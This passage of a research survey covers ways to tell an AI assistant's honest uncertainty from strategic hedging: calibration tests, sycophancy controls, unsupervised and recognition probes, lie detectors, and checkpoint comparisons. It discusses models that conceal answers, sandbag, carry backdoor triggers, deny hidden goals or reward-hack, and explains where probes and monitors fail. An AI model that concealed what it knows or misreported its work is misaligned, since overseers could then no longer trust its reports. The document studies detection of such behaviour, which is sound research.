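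Newer models also overreact to scientific results. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models hypotheses, such as that a drug raises the activity of a gene in a certain kind of cancer cell. They showed the models up to 16 related experiments one at a time and recorded how each changed the model's log-odds. They used the true outcomes to calculate a slope, which is 1 if the changes are the right size. A slope of 0.5 would mean that when a model multiplies its odds by four, the evidence justifies only doubling them.

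Every model's slope was below 1, including those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The lowest was 0.13, for an open Qwen3 model answering without reasoning, so its updates were about eight times too large. Training a version of this model to give accurate probabilities raised the slope to 0.89. The original model also combined evidence badly. When it saw a supporting and an opposing result together, its odds differed by a factor of about 5.7 from those implied by adding the results' separate effects. Giving the assistant one clear piece of evidence is therefore safer than giving it a mixture.

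In forecasting, models seem to show the opposite fault. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared the change in models' forecasts after a news item with the change in the crowd forecast on Metaculus. Across 1,613 pairs of questions and news items, the models' stated probabilities matched the crowd's direction (up, down or unchanged) only 22% to 35% of the time. When asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time. Supplying all the news since the original forecast lowered this to 44%.

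Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models' updates were too small, but their main measure, the squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's, would also be large if the updates were too big or in the wrong direction. All six models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and some of the news may not have caused the crowd's change. The results therefore don't contradict those of Igoe and colleagues, but they rule out a single correction for all models and tasks.

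A tester needs a baseline from the same model on questions where it has no reason to hedge. Suppose that on those questions, decisive evidence multiplies the model's odds for the supported answer by 50. If evidence of the same kind and strength multiplies them by only 2 on the question about lost records, ordinary underreaction doesn't explain the difference. The tester would then change the reward for a vague answer to see whether the model is hedging strategically.

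### Evidence and deference

An assistant may drop its hedge mainly because the user seems to want an answer, rather than because of the evidence. Atwell and colleagues separate these causes by giving a model the same evidence in three prompts. One contains no opinion, another adds that a named person believes the claim, and the last adds that the user believes it. The difference between the model's responses to the last two prompts measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, because those prompts differ only in who holds the belief.

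The results varied widely between models. For Llama 3.2 1B, the named person's belief had no significant effect, but attributing it to the user raised the log-odds by 1.16, enough to move a belief from 50% to 76%. GPT-4o mini's log-odds rose by 0.40 in total, but 0.32 of that came from the named person's belief. A tester who compared only the first and last prompts would have attributed the whole change to deference to the user. Atwell and colleagues point out that the named person isn't a perfect control, because mentioning a single opinion may hint at what the user thinks.

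Deference to the user can also bring an assistant to the right confidence even when it hasn't weighed the evidence properly. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had updated too little on the evidence, the user's opinion pushed it closer to the value implied by its own probabilities, and its error fell by about 9 percentage points. When it had updated too much, the same opinion increased its error by about 3 points.

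Users often want a definite answer but don't mind which one they get. The tester can separate the effect of this pressure from the effect of the evidence by running four conversations: the original question alone, with "I need a yes or no" added, with the trial run's results added, and with both added. If the request alone removes the hedge, either lack of information probably wasn't the only reason for hedging, or the assistant is now guessing to please the user. Forcing a guess repeatedly can help the tester tell which.

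### Irrelevant, false and reversed evidence

The assistant might also respond to extra text regardless of what it says. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested this with two older models by adding several kinds of text to a question. Conflicting text contradicted the facts needed for the answer, and mixed text combined the true facts with contradictions of some of them. The table gives average stated confidence, with accuracy in brackets.

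| Added text | GPT-4o, science | GPT-3.5, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% (73%) | 74% (8%) |
| True | 99% (92%) | 100% (95%) |
| Irrelevant | 86% (70%) | 77% (7%) |
| Conflicting | 88% (68%) | 93% (2%) |
| Mixed | 98% (91%) | 95% (78%) |

Irrelevant text lowered GPT-4o's confidence by about six points on the science questions, when it should have had no effect. Kim and colleagues found that text from a completely different field had a smaller effect. A tester should therefore also run the test with irrelevant text of the same length and subject as the real evidence, and subtract its effect from that of the evidence.

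On the mathematics problems, false working raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. So a rise in confidence doesn't show that a model has checked the evidence. Accepting false evidence is a fault when the model could have found the error, as it could in a mathematics problem. But an assistant that can't inspect the database can't detect a forged record count, so even an honest assistant should believe it.

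Reversed evidence is more useful because it can reveal the belief behind a hedge. In one conversation, the tester reports a trial run in which all the records survived. In another, the tester gives an equally reliable report in the same form, but with some records missing. If both reports have a likelihood ratio of 9, in opposite directions, an assistant that honestly starts at 50% confidence that the change is safe should move to 90% after the good report and 10% after the bad one.

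Suppose the assistant says 50% but is really 90% sure that the change is safe. If the evidence leads it to report its belief openly, it will say 98.8% after the good report and 50% after the bad one. These are odds of 81 and 1, whose geometric mean is 9, or 90%. The effects of the two reports cancel, so averaging the log-odds recovers the assistant's belief before it saw either report. Moderately strong evidence works better here than decisive evidence, which would push both answers so close to 0% or 100% that rounding would hide whether the assistant started at 50% or 90%.

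A suggested answer, even with no evidence behind it, might be enough to tell uncertainty from hedging. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) put a possible answer into the prompt and repeated the question. They expected a model that lacked a fact to copy the suggestion, and one facing a question with many valid answers to copy it less. Without training on labels, the method predicted better than chance whether a larger model would be certain. Similarly, an assistant that doesn't know whether records will be lost should be easy to sway toward either answer, while one with a firm answer should resist the suggestion that contradicts it. A deferential assistant would follow both suggestions whatever it knew, so the tester should attribute them to someone other than the user.

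The reversed test fails if the assistant overweights opposing evidence, as Gemma did. Its confidence falls too far after the bad report, which pulls the average toward 50% and makes a hidden belief look weaker than it is. The test also fails if the assistant says "about 50%" after both reports, because the average is then the same as it would be for Ben, who is honestly unsure and hard to persuade. But Ben would change his mind about a particular toss if he saw it land, so the tester can follow up with decisive evidence about the case itself.

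## Reading belief from activations without labels

An assistant that says "about 50%" whatever evidence it sees, and bets accordingly, looks honestly unsure to anyone who can observe only its behaviour. A tester with access to the model's internals can also examine its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes, one list per token (3,584 numbers each in Qwen2-7B). Activations pass information to later layers, and some of it never reaches the reply. If the assistant has worked out that a database change is safe, its activations may reflect this even when it answers "hard to say".

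A linear probe reads this information by giving each number a weight and adding up the results:

*p* = σ(*θ* · *φ* + *b*),

where *φ* is the list of activations, *θ* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ turns the total into a probability. Researchers usually choose the weights by fitting the probe to statements they have labelled true or false. A tester without labels has to fit it to something else.

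### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns and colleagues replaced the labels with the negation check. In their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), they write out each question in a set of yes/no questions twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". They run the model on both versions and record its activations at the last token. The two sets of activations differ partly because one comes from text ending in "Yes" and the other from text ending in "No". To remove that difference, they subtract the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Ideally, this leaves only the difference between a true statement and a false one.

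They then adjust the weights to minimise the sum of the two penalties from the negation check, averaged over all the questions:

(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²,

where *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probe's probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" versions. The final estimate that the answer is yes is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻.

A probe can satisfy the first term by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so the second term is needed to make it commit. The second term isn't enough alone, because a probe can satisfy it by giving every statement a probability of 0. Together, the terms push one probability in each pair toward 1 and the other toward 0, whether or not the model knows the answer.

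Suppose the assistant has no idea whether the change loses records, and its activations for the two versions are identical after the subtraction. The probe has to give both the same probability. The penalty is lowest, at 0.2, when both are 0.4, and the final estimate is (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5, which is correct. But real activations are hardly ever identical. If they differ in any way the probe can use, it can bring the penalty close to zero by giving one version a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

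Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero penalty by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" version 1 and the "No" version 0 for every question that mentions a customer, and the reverse for every other question. The two probabilities for each question would add up to 1 and the smaller would be 0, so the penalty would be zero. Which property a real probe picks up depends on what is prominent in the activations.

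To show this, they used probes to classify movie reviews as positive or negative from the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When each prompt ended in "Banana" or "Shed" at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompt mentioned what an expert called Alice thought of the review, the probes learned to detect Alice's opinion. If an engineer writes "I think this is safe", a probe could therefore detect the engineer's opinion instead of the assistant's.

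In the original experiments, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, better than the models' own answers (67.2%) but worse than a probe fitted with labels (83.7%). In a test closer to hedging, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS therefore recovered correct answers that the model had stopped giving. Most of the other models weren't misled by the prompt, so the evidence for this comes from one model.

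CCS also doesn't determine which end of its scale means "yes". Burns and colleagues used the assignment that gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels, though they describe a way to avoid labels in principle. The research group EleutherAI warns that CCS varies so much between runs that finding a good probe may take many attempts. Without labels, a tester can compare attempts only by their penalty, and Farquhar and colleagues proved that a low penalty doesn't mean the probe has found the truth.

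### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* takes a different approach that uses token probabilities instead of activations. Its algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), assigns "true" or "false" to a whole set of statements and scores the assignment by

*U* = *α* Σ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labelled statements) − number of contradictions,

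where *yᵢ* is the label for statement *xᵢ* and *α* sets the balance between the terms. The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others. Calling everything true would also make the labels predictable, so the second term penalizes contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to the same problem. The algorithm starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that doesn't.

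ICM works only for concepts the model has already learned to associate with the task. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance. It also labels every statement true or false, with no option for "can't tell", so the labels alone don't show a tester which answers the model actually had.

### Harder conditions for methods without labels

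*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tests CCS and related methods under conditions a real tester is likely to face. It also covers probes trained with labels on an easier task (comparing the sizes of numbers).

The first challenge is a prominent feature other than truth. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. Adding a professor's opinion that favoured one solution at random lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Odd punctuation changed it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. On politicians' statements, almost every method tracked political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes fixing this by grouping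 similar activations and normalising each group separately, but that made no appreciable difference when the researchers tried it on the professor's opinions.

Most examples may also have the same answer. If nearly all the database changes an engineer asks about are safe, the tester has few unsafe ones to fit the probe to. The researchers tested this with sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them achieved an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons instead reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model. Imbalance didn't hurt CCS on the mathematics problems, where it did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were.

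The third challenge, questions with no definite answer, matters most for hedging. The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions. A good method should place the opinions in the middle of its scale. They calculated the share of the variance in all the scores that came from differences among the mathematics scores. This share is 100% if every opinion gets the average mathematics score, and 50% if both groups have the same distribution. It was below 60% for every method without labels for the task, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. If the two groups have the same average, a share of 60% means the opinion scores are 82% as spread out as the mathematics scores.

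CCS partly failed in another way, by separating the mathematics from the politics. Either failure would mislead someone studying hedges, because these methods may give a confident reading even when an assistant honestly can't answer, which makes the hedge look like a withheld answer. Combining many probes, or combining CCS with the labelled easy task, sometimes helped, but not reliably.

### What a probe should predict

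A tester could train the probe to predict how much the model's sampled answers vary, which avoids forcing it to commit to an answer and requires repeated sampling but no labels. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that such probes failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. Probes trained on correctness did separate them, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

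The choice of questions explains much of the difference. Models often repeat misconceptions consistently, so the entropy of their answers is low whether they are right or wrong. On four of the models, entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60, while CCS ranged from 0.54 to 0.85. On three ordinary question sets, the probability that Qwen2-7B assigned to its answer being true did about as well as the activations, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95.

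Probes trained on correctness aren't quite suited to studying hedges either, because the answer a model withholds may be false. For example, an assistant might firmly believe that a harmful change is safe but say "hard to say". If a probe detects the error, the model may have real doubts, or the probe may have learned what misconceptions look like. A probe trained on entropy comes closer to measuring whether the model has an answer, but it mainly approximates sampling with less compute and, like sampling, misses errors that the model repeats.

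Probes trained on correctness also depend on their training data. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, and these had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on other question sets. Training on several sets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models.

A probe may learn which answer the model is about to give instead of which one is true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The system prompt gives a model a secret flag, either 0 or 1, and the model earns points for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be tracking either.

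In rival conversations, the truth and the model's answer are opposites. A probe trained only on ally conversations with Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations, so it ranked almost every case backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the information was still there. The first probe's low score therefore does not mean that the model had hidden or lost the truth. The probes trained on both kinds had about twice as many training examples, and they may have been reading a stored copy of the flag, since the prompt stated it.

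A probe trained only on questions that the assistant answers openly may learn to detect the answer the assistant is about to give instead of what it believes. When the assistant hedges, it isn't about to give an answer, so the probe would find nothing and even a strategic hedge would look honest. To avoid this, the training data should include questions that the assistant can answer but has been instructed not to.

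Jayabahu also found that retraining a probe for each prompt can create differences that a fixed probe doesn't show. For one prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B, a retrained probe and a fixed one both scored perfectly on new ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986. A tester comparing hedges with and without an incentive should therefore use the same probe for both.

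### The Probe of Internal Recognition

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, September 2026) adapts a forensic method called the Concealed Information Test. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the true one. The Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR) applies this idea to the answer options for a question.

The tester first collects questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything. For each question *q*, the tester records the activations *x* at the last token of every option, then subtracts the average for the wrong options from the activations for the right one. Averaging these differences over the set of known questions *K* gives the contrast direction:

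*w* = (1/|*K*|) Σ [*x*(right option) − average *x*(wrong options)].

For a new question, each option *j* gets a recognition score *rⱼ* = *xⱼ* · *w*, and the option with the highest score counts as the one the model recognises. Features that all the options share, such as the topic, cancel out because the scores are compared within a single question.

A divergence score then compares the recognised option with the model's actual reply *ŷ*:

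*D* = max *rⱼ* − *r*(*ŷ*).

Suppose the coding assistant is given four possible dates for the last backup: 3 March, 3 April, 3 May and 3 June. Their recognition scores are 2.0, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. If it replies "3 May", *D* is 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4, which suggests that it recognises 3 March but isn't reporting it. If it recognised none of the dates, the scores might be 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and the same reply would give a *D* of only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

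Dingeto told eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. PIR identified the concealed answer 70% to 87% of the time, with each option position weighted equally. On questions the models didn't know, it picked the right option 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. PIR also worked on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to give wrong answers unless the prompt contained a trigger (85%), and on one that other researchers had locked with a password (93%). It was less accurate, at 63%, on a version trained to imitate a less capable model.

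After Dingeto used unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma 2 9B, the probe's recognition on those questions also fell, from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never known. In another experiment, adding the contrast direction to the activations of a wrong option made the model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. So the model uses the information that the probe reads, at least to some extent.

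PIR avoided the confusion that Jayabahu describes, even though Dingeto calculated the direction only from honest answers. One reason may be the choice of layer. In Gemma 2 9B, recognition peaked at layer 24 of 43 and fell back toward the unknown-question level near the output. Jayabahu's ally-trained probes were also accurate in earlier layers and wrong in later ones. Another reason may be that with four options, the right answer isn't simply the opposite of the one the model gives.

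The harder task is to tell whether a model that gives a wrong reply is concealing the answer or doesn't know it. The table compares PIR with features of the model's outputs, such as the entropy of its answer probabilities.

| Version of Gemma 2 9B | PIR (AUROC) | Outputs only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.718 | 0.645 | not reported |
| Locked with a password | 0.892 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
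| Altered by circuit-breaking, a safety method | 0.848 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

The last two models gave their wrong answers with low confidence, so their outputs already revealed a lot. Dingeto instead told a model to conceal its answers and compared them with honest ones. As the false answers became more confident, the AUROC from outputs fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while PIR's stayed near 0.95.

### Applying recognition to a hedge

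All of these tests used wrong answers. A hedge such as "Hard to tell" selects none of the four dates, so there is no *r*(*ŷ*) to subtract and the divergence score is undefined. A tester could instead use the highest recognition score, as Dingeto did for questions without answer options. Dingeto used the model's own sampled answers as candidates, and the highest score separated concealed answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.776. The same procedure could be applied to hedges, but no one appears to have tried it.

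PIR also needs some labels, because someone has to confirm which answers are correct before calculating the direction. Ten labeled questions were enough to recover 82% of the concealed answers in one test, and a direction from one question set worked almost as well on others. A tester can therefore use easy questions with known answers to study hard ones whose answers are unknown. Dingeto also tried an unsupervised version that uses the main direction of variation among the options. It was right 81.2% of the time on a general knowledge test, compared with 82.5% for the standard version, though labels still helped to select the direction.

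The divergence detector needs a copy of the model from before it learned to conceal. Dingeto had such copies because most of the concealment came from later training. A company can keep old checkpoints of its assistant, but it may not know which one to use if the hedging developed gradually over post-training.

The most serious limit concerns partial knowledge. A question counted as known only if the model answered it correctly in every rotation of the options, and Dingeto notes that this rule discards questions the model doesn't answer robustly. Honest hedges often occur on such questions. An assistant that is 60% sure of March probably recognises it more strongly than the other dates, but may still be right to hedge when a mistake would have serious consequences. A tester would therefore need to know how recognition scores rise with confidence, perhaps by comparing them with answer concentration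 on questions where the assistant has no reason to hedge.

### Lie detectors and feigned inability

Lie detectors test whether the model believes what it has just said, which requires no list of possible answers. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested several of these detectors at the UK AI Security Institute. The Apollo probe checks the activations behind the reply itself for dishonesty. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations at the model's answer to a follow-up question about whether it lied. A third detector uses the token probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes/no questions.

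They first told models to lie about trivia. They then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked that the models' written reasoning showed the belief. The table gives the medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the detector catches and the share of honest replies it labels honest, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
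|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's AUROC fell less than its accuracy, so part of its failure came from the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary conversations. The probe still ranked many lies above honest replies, but a tester without labelled lies wouldn't know where to set the threshold. A model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the belief. These results come from artificial cases because researchers lack verified examples of deception that arose on its own.

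Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues got better results in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) with larger probes and about 153,000 training conversations in which the context or common knowledge showed whether a statement was false. They then tested the probes on eight models that denied having a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' study, and compared these false denials with true denials of goals that the models didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that concealed a belief about the user's gender.

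The AUROC was only 0.63 for the remaining model, which underperforms on mathematics questions in English. This model comes closest to hedging, because it feigns inability. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working correctly and that the model didn't necessarily believe it was underperforming when asked. As evidence, they report that the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. If they are right, a model can withhold an answer without holding any belief about it that a lie detector could find. Even in this case, the probe scored the model's denial that it was underperforming, not its bad mathematics.

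Context also affected another model, which had learned to steer business customers toward a fictional company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free version. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. A tester should therefore read the activations in the conversation where the hedge occurs.

Asking the models worked about as well as probing them. After each denial, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the most flexible probe. A tester who has access to a model's token probabilities but not its activations may therefore lose little.

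A more basic problem for lie detectors is that a hedge can mislead without being false. Hollinsworth and colleagues define a knowing falsehood as a statement the model believes to be false, and they exclude statements that are true but misleading. "I don't know" can be a knowing falsehood. But "the change could possibly lose records" is true even if the assistant is 99% sure that it won't, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

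Another of their experiments could be adapted to test probes on hedges. They asked models each multiple-choice question ten times, kept the questions that got the same answer every time, and then added a hint that favoured a different answer. On most of the larger models, the best probes detected almost perfectly which replies departed from the model's usual answer. A tester could replace the hint with a reward for vagueness. Hedges on questions with ten matching answers could then serve as examples of withheld answers, and hedges on questions with varying answers as examples of ignorance. This needs no labels, but it can't show that a probe detects anything that repeated sampling would miss.

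### How much a probe reading can settle

Suppose one in ten of the coding assistant's hedges conceals a usable answer, and a probe classifies 85% of each kind correctly. Out of 1,000 hedges, it flags 85 of the 100 that conceal an answer and 135 of the 900 that don't, so only 39% of the flagged hedges conceal one. At 65% accuracy, the highest that any of Cooney and colleagues' probes achieved on models trained to lie, the share falls to 17%. A probe can therefore raise or lower the probability that a particular hedge is honest, but it can't settle the question.

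A probe fitted without labels is most useful alongside tests that fail for different reasons. If the assistant gives the same forced guess in 19 of 20 samples and a probe also finds a clear answer, ignorance is a poor explanation for the hedge. The two results aren't fully independent, because both can reflect the same false belief. A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence of ignorance, since the tester may have read the wrong layer or fitted the probe to the wrong feature. Training a model against a probe can also make the probe fail.

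To tell a strategic hedge from a habitual one, the tester still has to change the reward for vagueness, then read the activations again with the same probe. If the assistant hedges more when vagueness is rewarded but the answer read from its activations is equally clear, a loss of confidence probably didn't cause the extra hedging.

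## Comparing hedging before and after training

A developer who keeps checkpoints of a model can check whether training caused its hedging. One possible cause is consistency training, which rewards a model for giving consistent answers, for example across repeated samples or reworded questions. It needs no labels, and a model that always replies "I can't tell" is perfectly consistent. If, after this training, a model hedges more on questions it can still answer correctly when forced to, the extra hedging doesn't come from lost knowledge.

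### Three versions of one model

The comparison needs a starting checkpoint, a copy given consistency training, and a control copy given the same amount of other training. The control is needed because almost any further training can change how a model words its replies. Each version answers the same questions freely, which shows how often it hedges. Each version is also forced to guess the answers repeatedly, and how often those guesses agree measures its confidence.

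Suppose a developer runs the comparison on a coding assistant with 400 questions about database changes. These are invented numbers:

| Version | Forced-guess confidence | Replies that hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.85 | 20% |
| Consistency-trained copy | 0.85 | 55% |
| Control copy | 0.85 | 25% |

Hedging rose by 35 percentage points in one copy and 5 in the other, a difference of 30 points. With 400 questions, the standard error of that difference is only about 3 points. Training runs also differ by chance, so the developer should train several copies of each kind.

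An average confidence of 0.85 can hide changes on individual questions. If confidence rose to 1.00 on half of them and fell to 0.70 on the rest, the average would be the same, and all the extra hedges might be on the questions where it fell. A copy could also lose a correct answer and give a wrong one just as consistently. The developer can check for this without labels by comparing each forced answer with the starting checkpoint's. Lost knowledge can't easily explain new hedges on questions where both the answer and its concentration are unchanged.

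Those hedges could still be habitual, so the developer would next tell the copy that vague replies lose points and see whether it commits.

No published study appears to have measured hedging in exactly this design, so the evidence comes from experiments on parts of it.

### Rewards that sharpen and rewards that favour the middle

Some kinds of consistency training should reduce hedging. Majority-vote training samples several answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common one. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. If the majority answer has probability *p*, a full round of training changes its odds to

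*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = exp(1/*β*) × *p*/(1 − *p*),

where *β* is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. At *β* = 1, an answer with 60% of the probability has 80% after one round and 92% after two. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but the probability still approaches 100% if the same answer keeps its majority and keeps gaining.

In experiments on mathematics problems, majority voting lowered the entropy of a small Qwen3 model's outputs faster than training on the correct answers did. The model was also trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related reward for low entropy. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's first preference, whether right or wrong.

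The effect reverses if a hedge counts as an answer. Suppose four of eight samples say "hard to say", three say "no" and one says "yes". The hedge wins the vote, so training makes it more common, even though the model leans toward "no". *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) suggests how such a reply could spread. A change that shifts all answers in the same way, such as toward a format or a preferred value, earns reward on every problem at once, while a change specific to one problem earns reward only on that problem. Adopting a stock hedge would shift all answers in the same way.

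*KnowRL* (2025) describes a similar shortcut, in which models trained with a consensus reward began writing tasks that were too simple or too complex because certain wordings made agreement easier. The researchers had to filter out phrases such as "generating images", since a text-only model readily agrees that it can't generate them.

Rewarding a model based on its stated probabilities can push them towards 0.5. The negation check penalises a model when its probabilities for a statement and its negation don't add up to 1. Answers of 0.9 and 0.1 pass, as do 0.5 and 0.5, but 0.5 is the only number a model can give to every question and always avoid a penalty. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads, and so gives 0.9 to both the statement and its negation, also ends up at 0.5 if training lowers both numbers equally.

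The choice of target matters in the same way when training combines answers to different wordings of a question. If a model says "no" 90% of the time under one wording and 30% under another, averaging produces a target of 60%, while a majority vote produces a target of 100%. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026) chose majority voting in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* because averaging increases entropy and they wanted decisive answers. The extra uncertainty from averaging could be honest, though, since the model's answers did vary with the wording.

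Developers can discourage a model from hedging toward 50%. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts, using a loss that gave roughly equal weight to consistency, accuracy and closeness to the original forecast. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. Inconsistency on negations fell by 89%, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%. Unlike the accuracy term, the closeness term doesn't need known outcomes. Before weighting, it adds (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16 to the loss when the model changes a forecast from 90% to 50%.

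### What consistency training has changed

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods in 602 training runs. They first fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then trained them for consistency. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a scoring rule, fell in 63% of runs, but sycophancy fell in only 25%.

They also ran the kind of control that a hedging comparison needs, training each model on one of its own replies per prompt with no scoring or selection for consistency. Under this control, sycophancy barely changed (−0.7 percentage points), compared with rises of 4.2 and 7.8 points under two of the consistency methods. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, so a developer without the control might have credited consistency with an improvement that came partly from training on the model's own text. The estimates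 are noisy, with standard deviations that often exceeded the average effect.

The earlier *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reported the opposite effect on sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models, since the earlier study used ordinary aligned models that usually gave sound answers to neutral prompts, while their own models were already sycophantic. Consistency training seems to reinforce what a model already does reliably. Sycophantic replies followed a rigid template of validation and praise, whereas reward hacking varied widely. Stock hedges are at least as uniform as the sycophantic replies, so training might entrench them in a model that already hedges often, but Africa and Mani didn't measure hedging.

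In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, compared them in pairs and earned reward for those it judged better. The reward was for argument quality, but the model also became more consistent. On ambiguous dilemmas from another dataset, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time after training, down from 14.3% before.

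After training, the share of hedged replies to everyday advice questions fell from 25.5% to 6.2%, while the share that accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. The model graded these replies itself, but a larger model that took no part in the training confirmed the direction of both changes. The model's judgment did not improve, as its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

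Counting hedge words would have been misleading, because "may" and "might" became more common in the model's arguments, which also became longer, even as its advice became more direct. A developer should therefore measure whether a reply commits to an answer. Putting four examples in the prompt also reduced hedged advice to 0.1% without any training. If a few examples remove the 30-point difference between the copies in the invented case, the extra hedging is probably stylistic.

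### How ordinary training changes confidence

Other kinds of post-training also change confidence, which can distort the comparison. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Tülu 3, an openly documented model built on Llama 3.1 8B, on 22,267 factual questions at each stage of its training. They counted an answer as confident if its average token probability was at least 0.95. The fourth column below is calculated from the two before it.

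| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Entropy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% | 3.63 |
| After example dialogues | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% | 2.82 |
| After preference training | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% | 2.15 |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% | 1.94 |

Confidence rose at every stage of training, and so did the share of confident answers that were wrong. A consistency-trained copy could lose some answers and still have a forced-guess confidence of 0.85, because training had inflated its confidence in the rest. Repeated sampling doesn't solve this problem, since the entropy of sampled answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in tuned ones.

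Longer replies can make a model's confidence seem to fall. One Mistral model learned during training to answer in full sentences, and afterward only 0.06% of its answers were both confident and wrong, fewer than before. Part of its uncertainty was about ordinary words such as "the", which lowered the average probability. But its entropy at the first token had fallen by 37%. When developers force a model to guess, they should therefore have it give only the answer.

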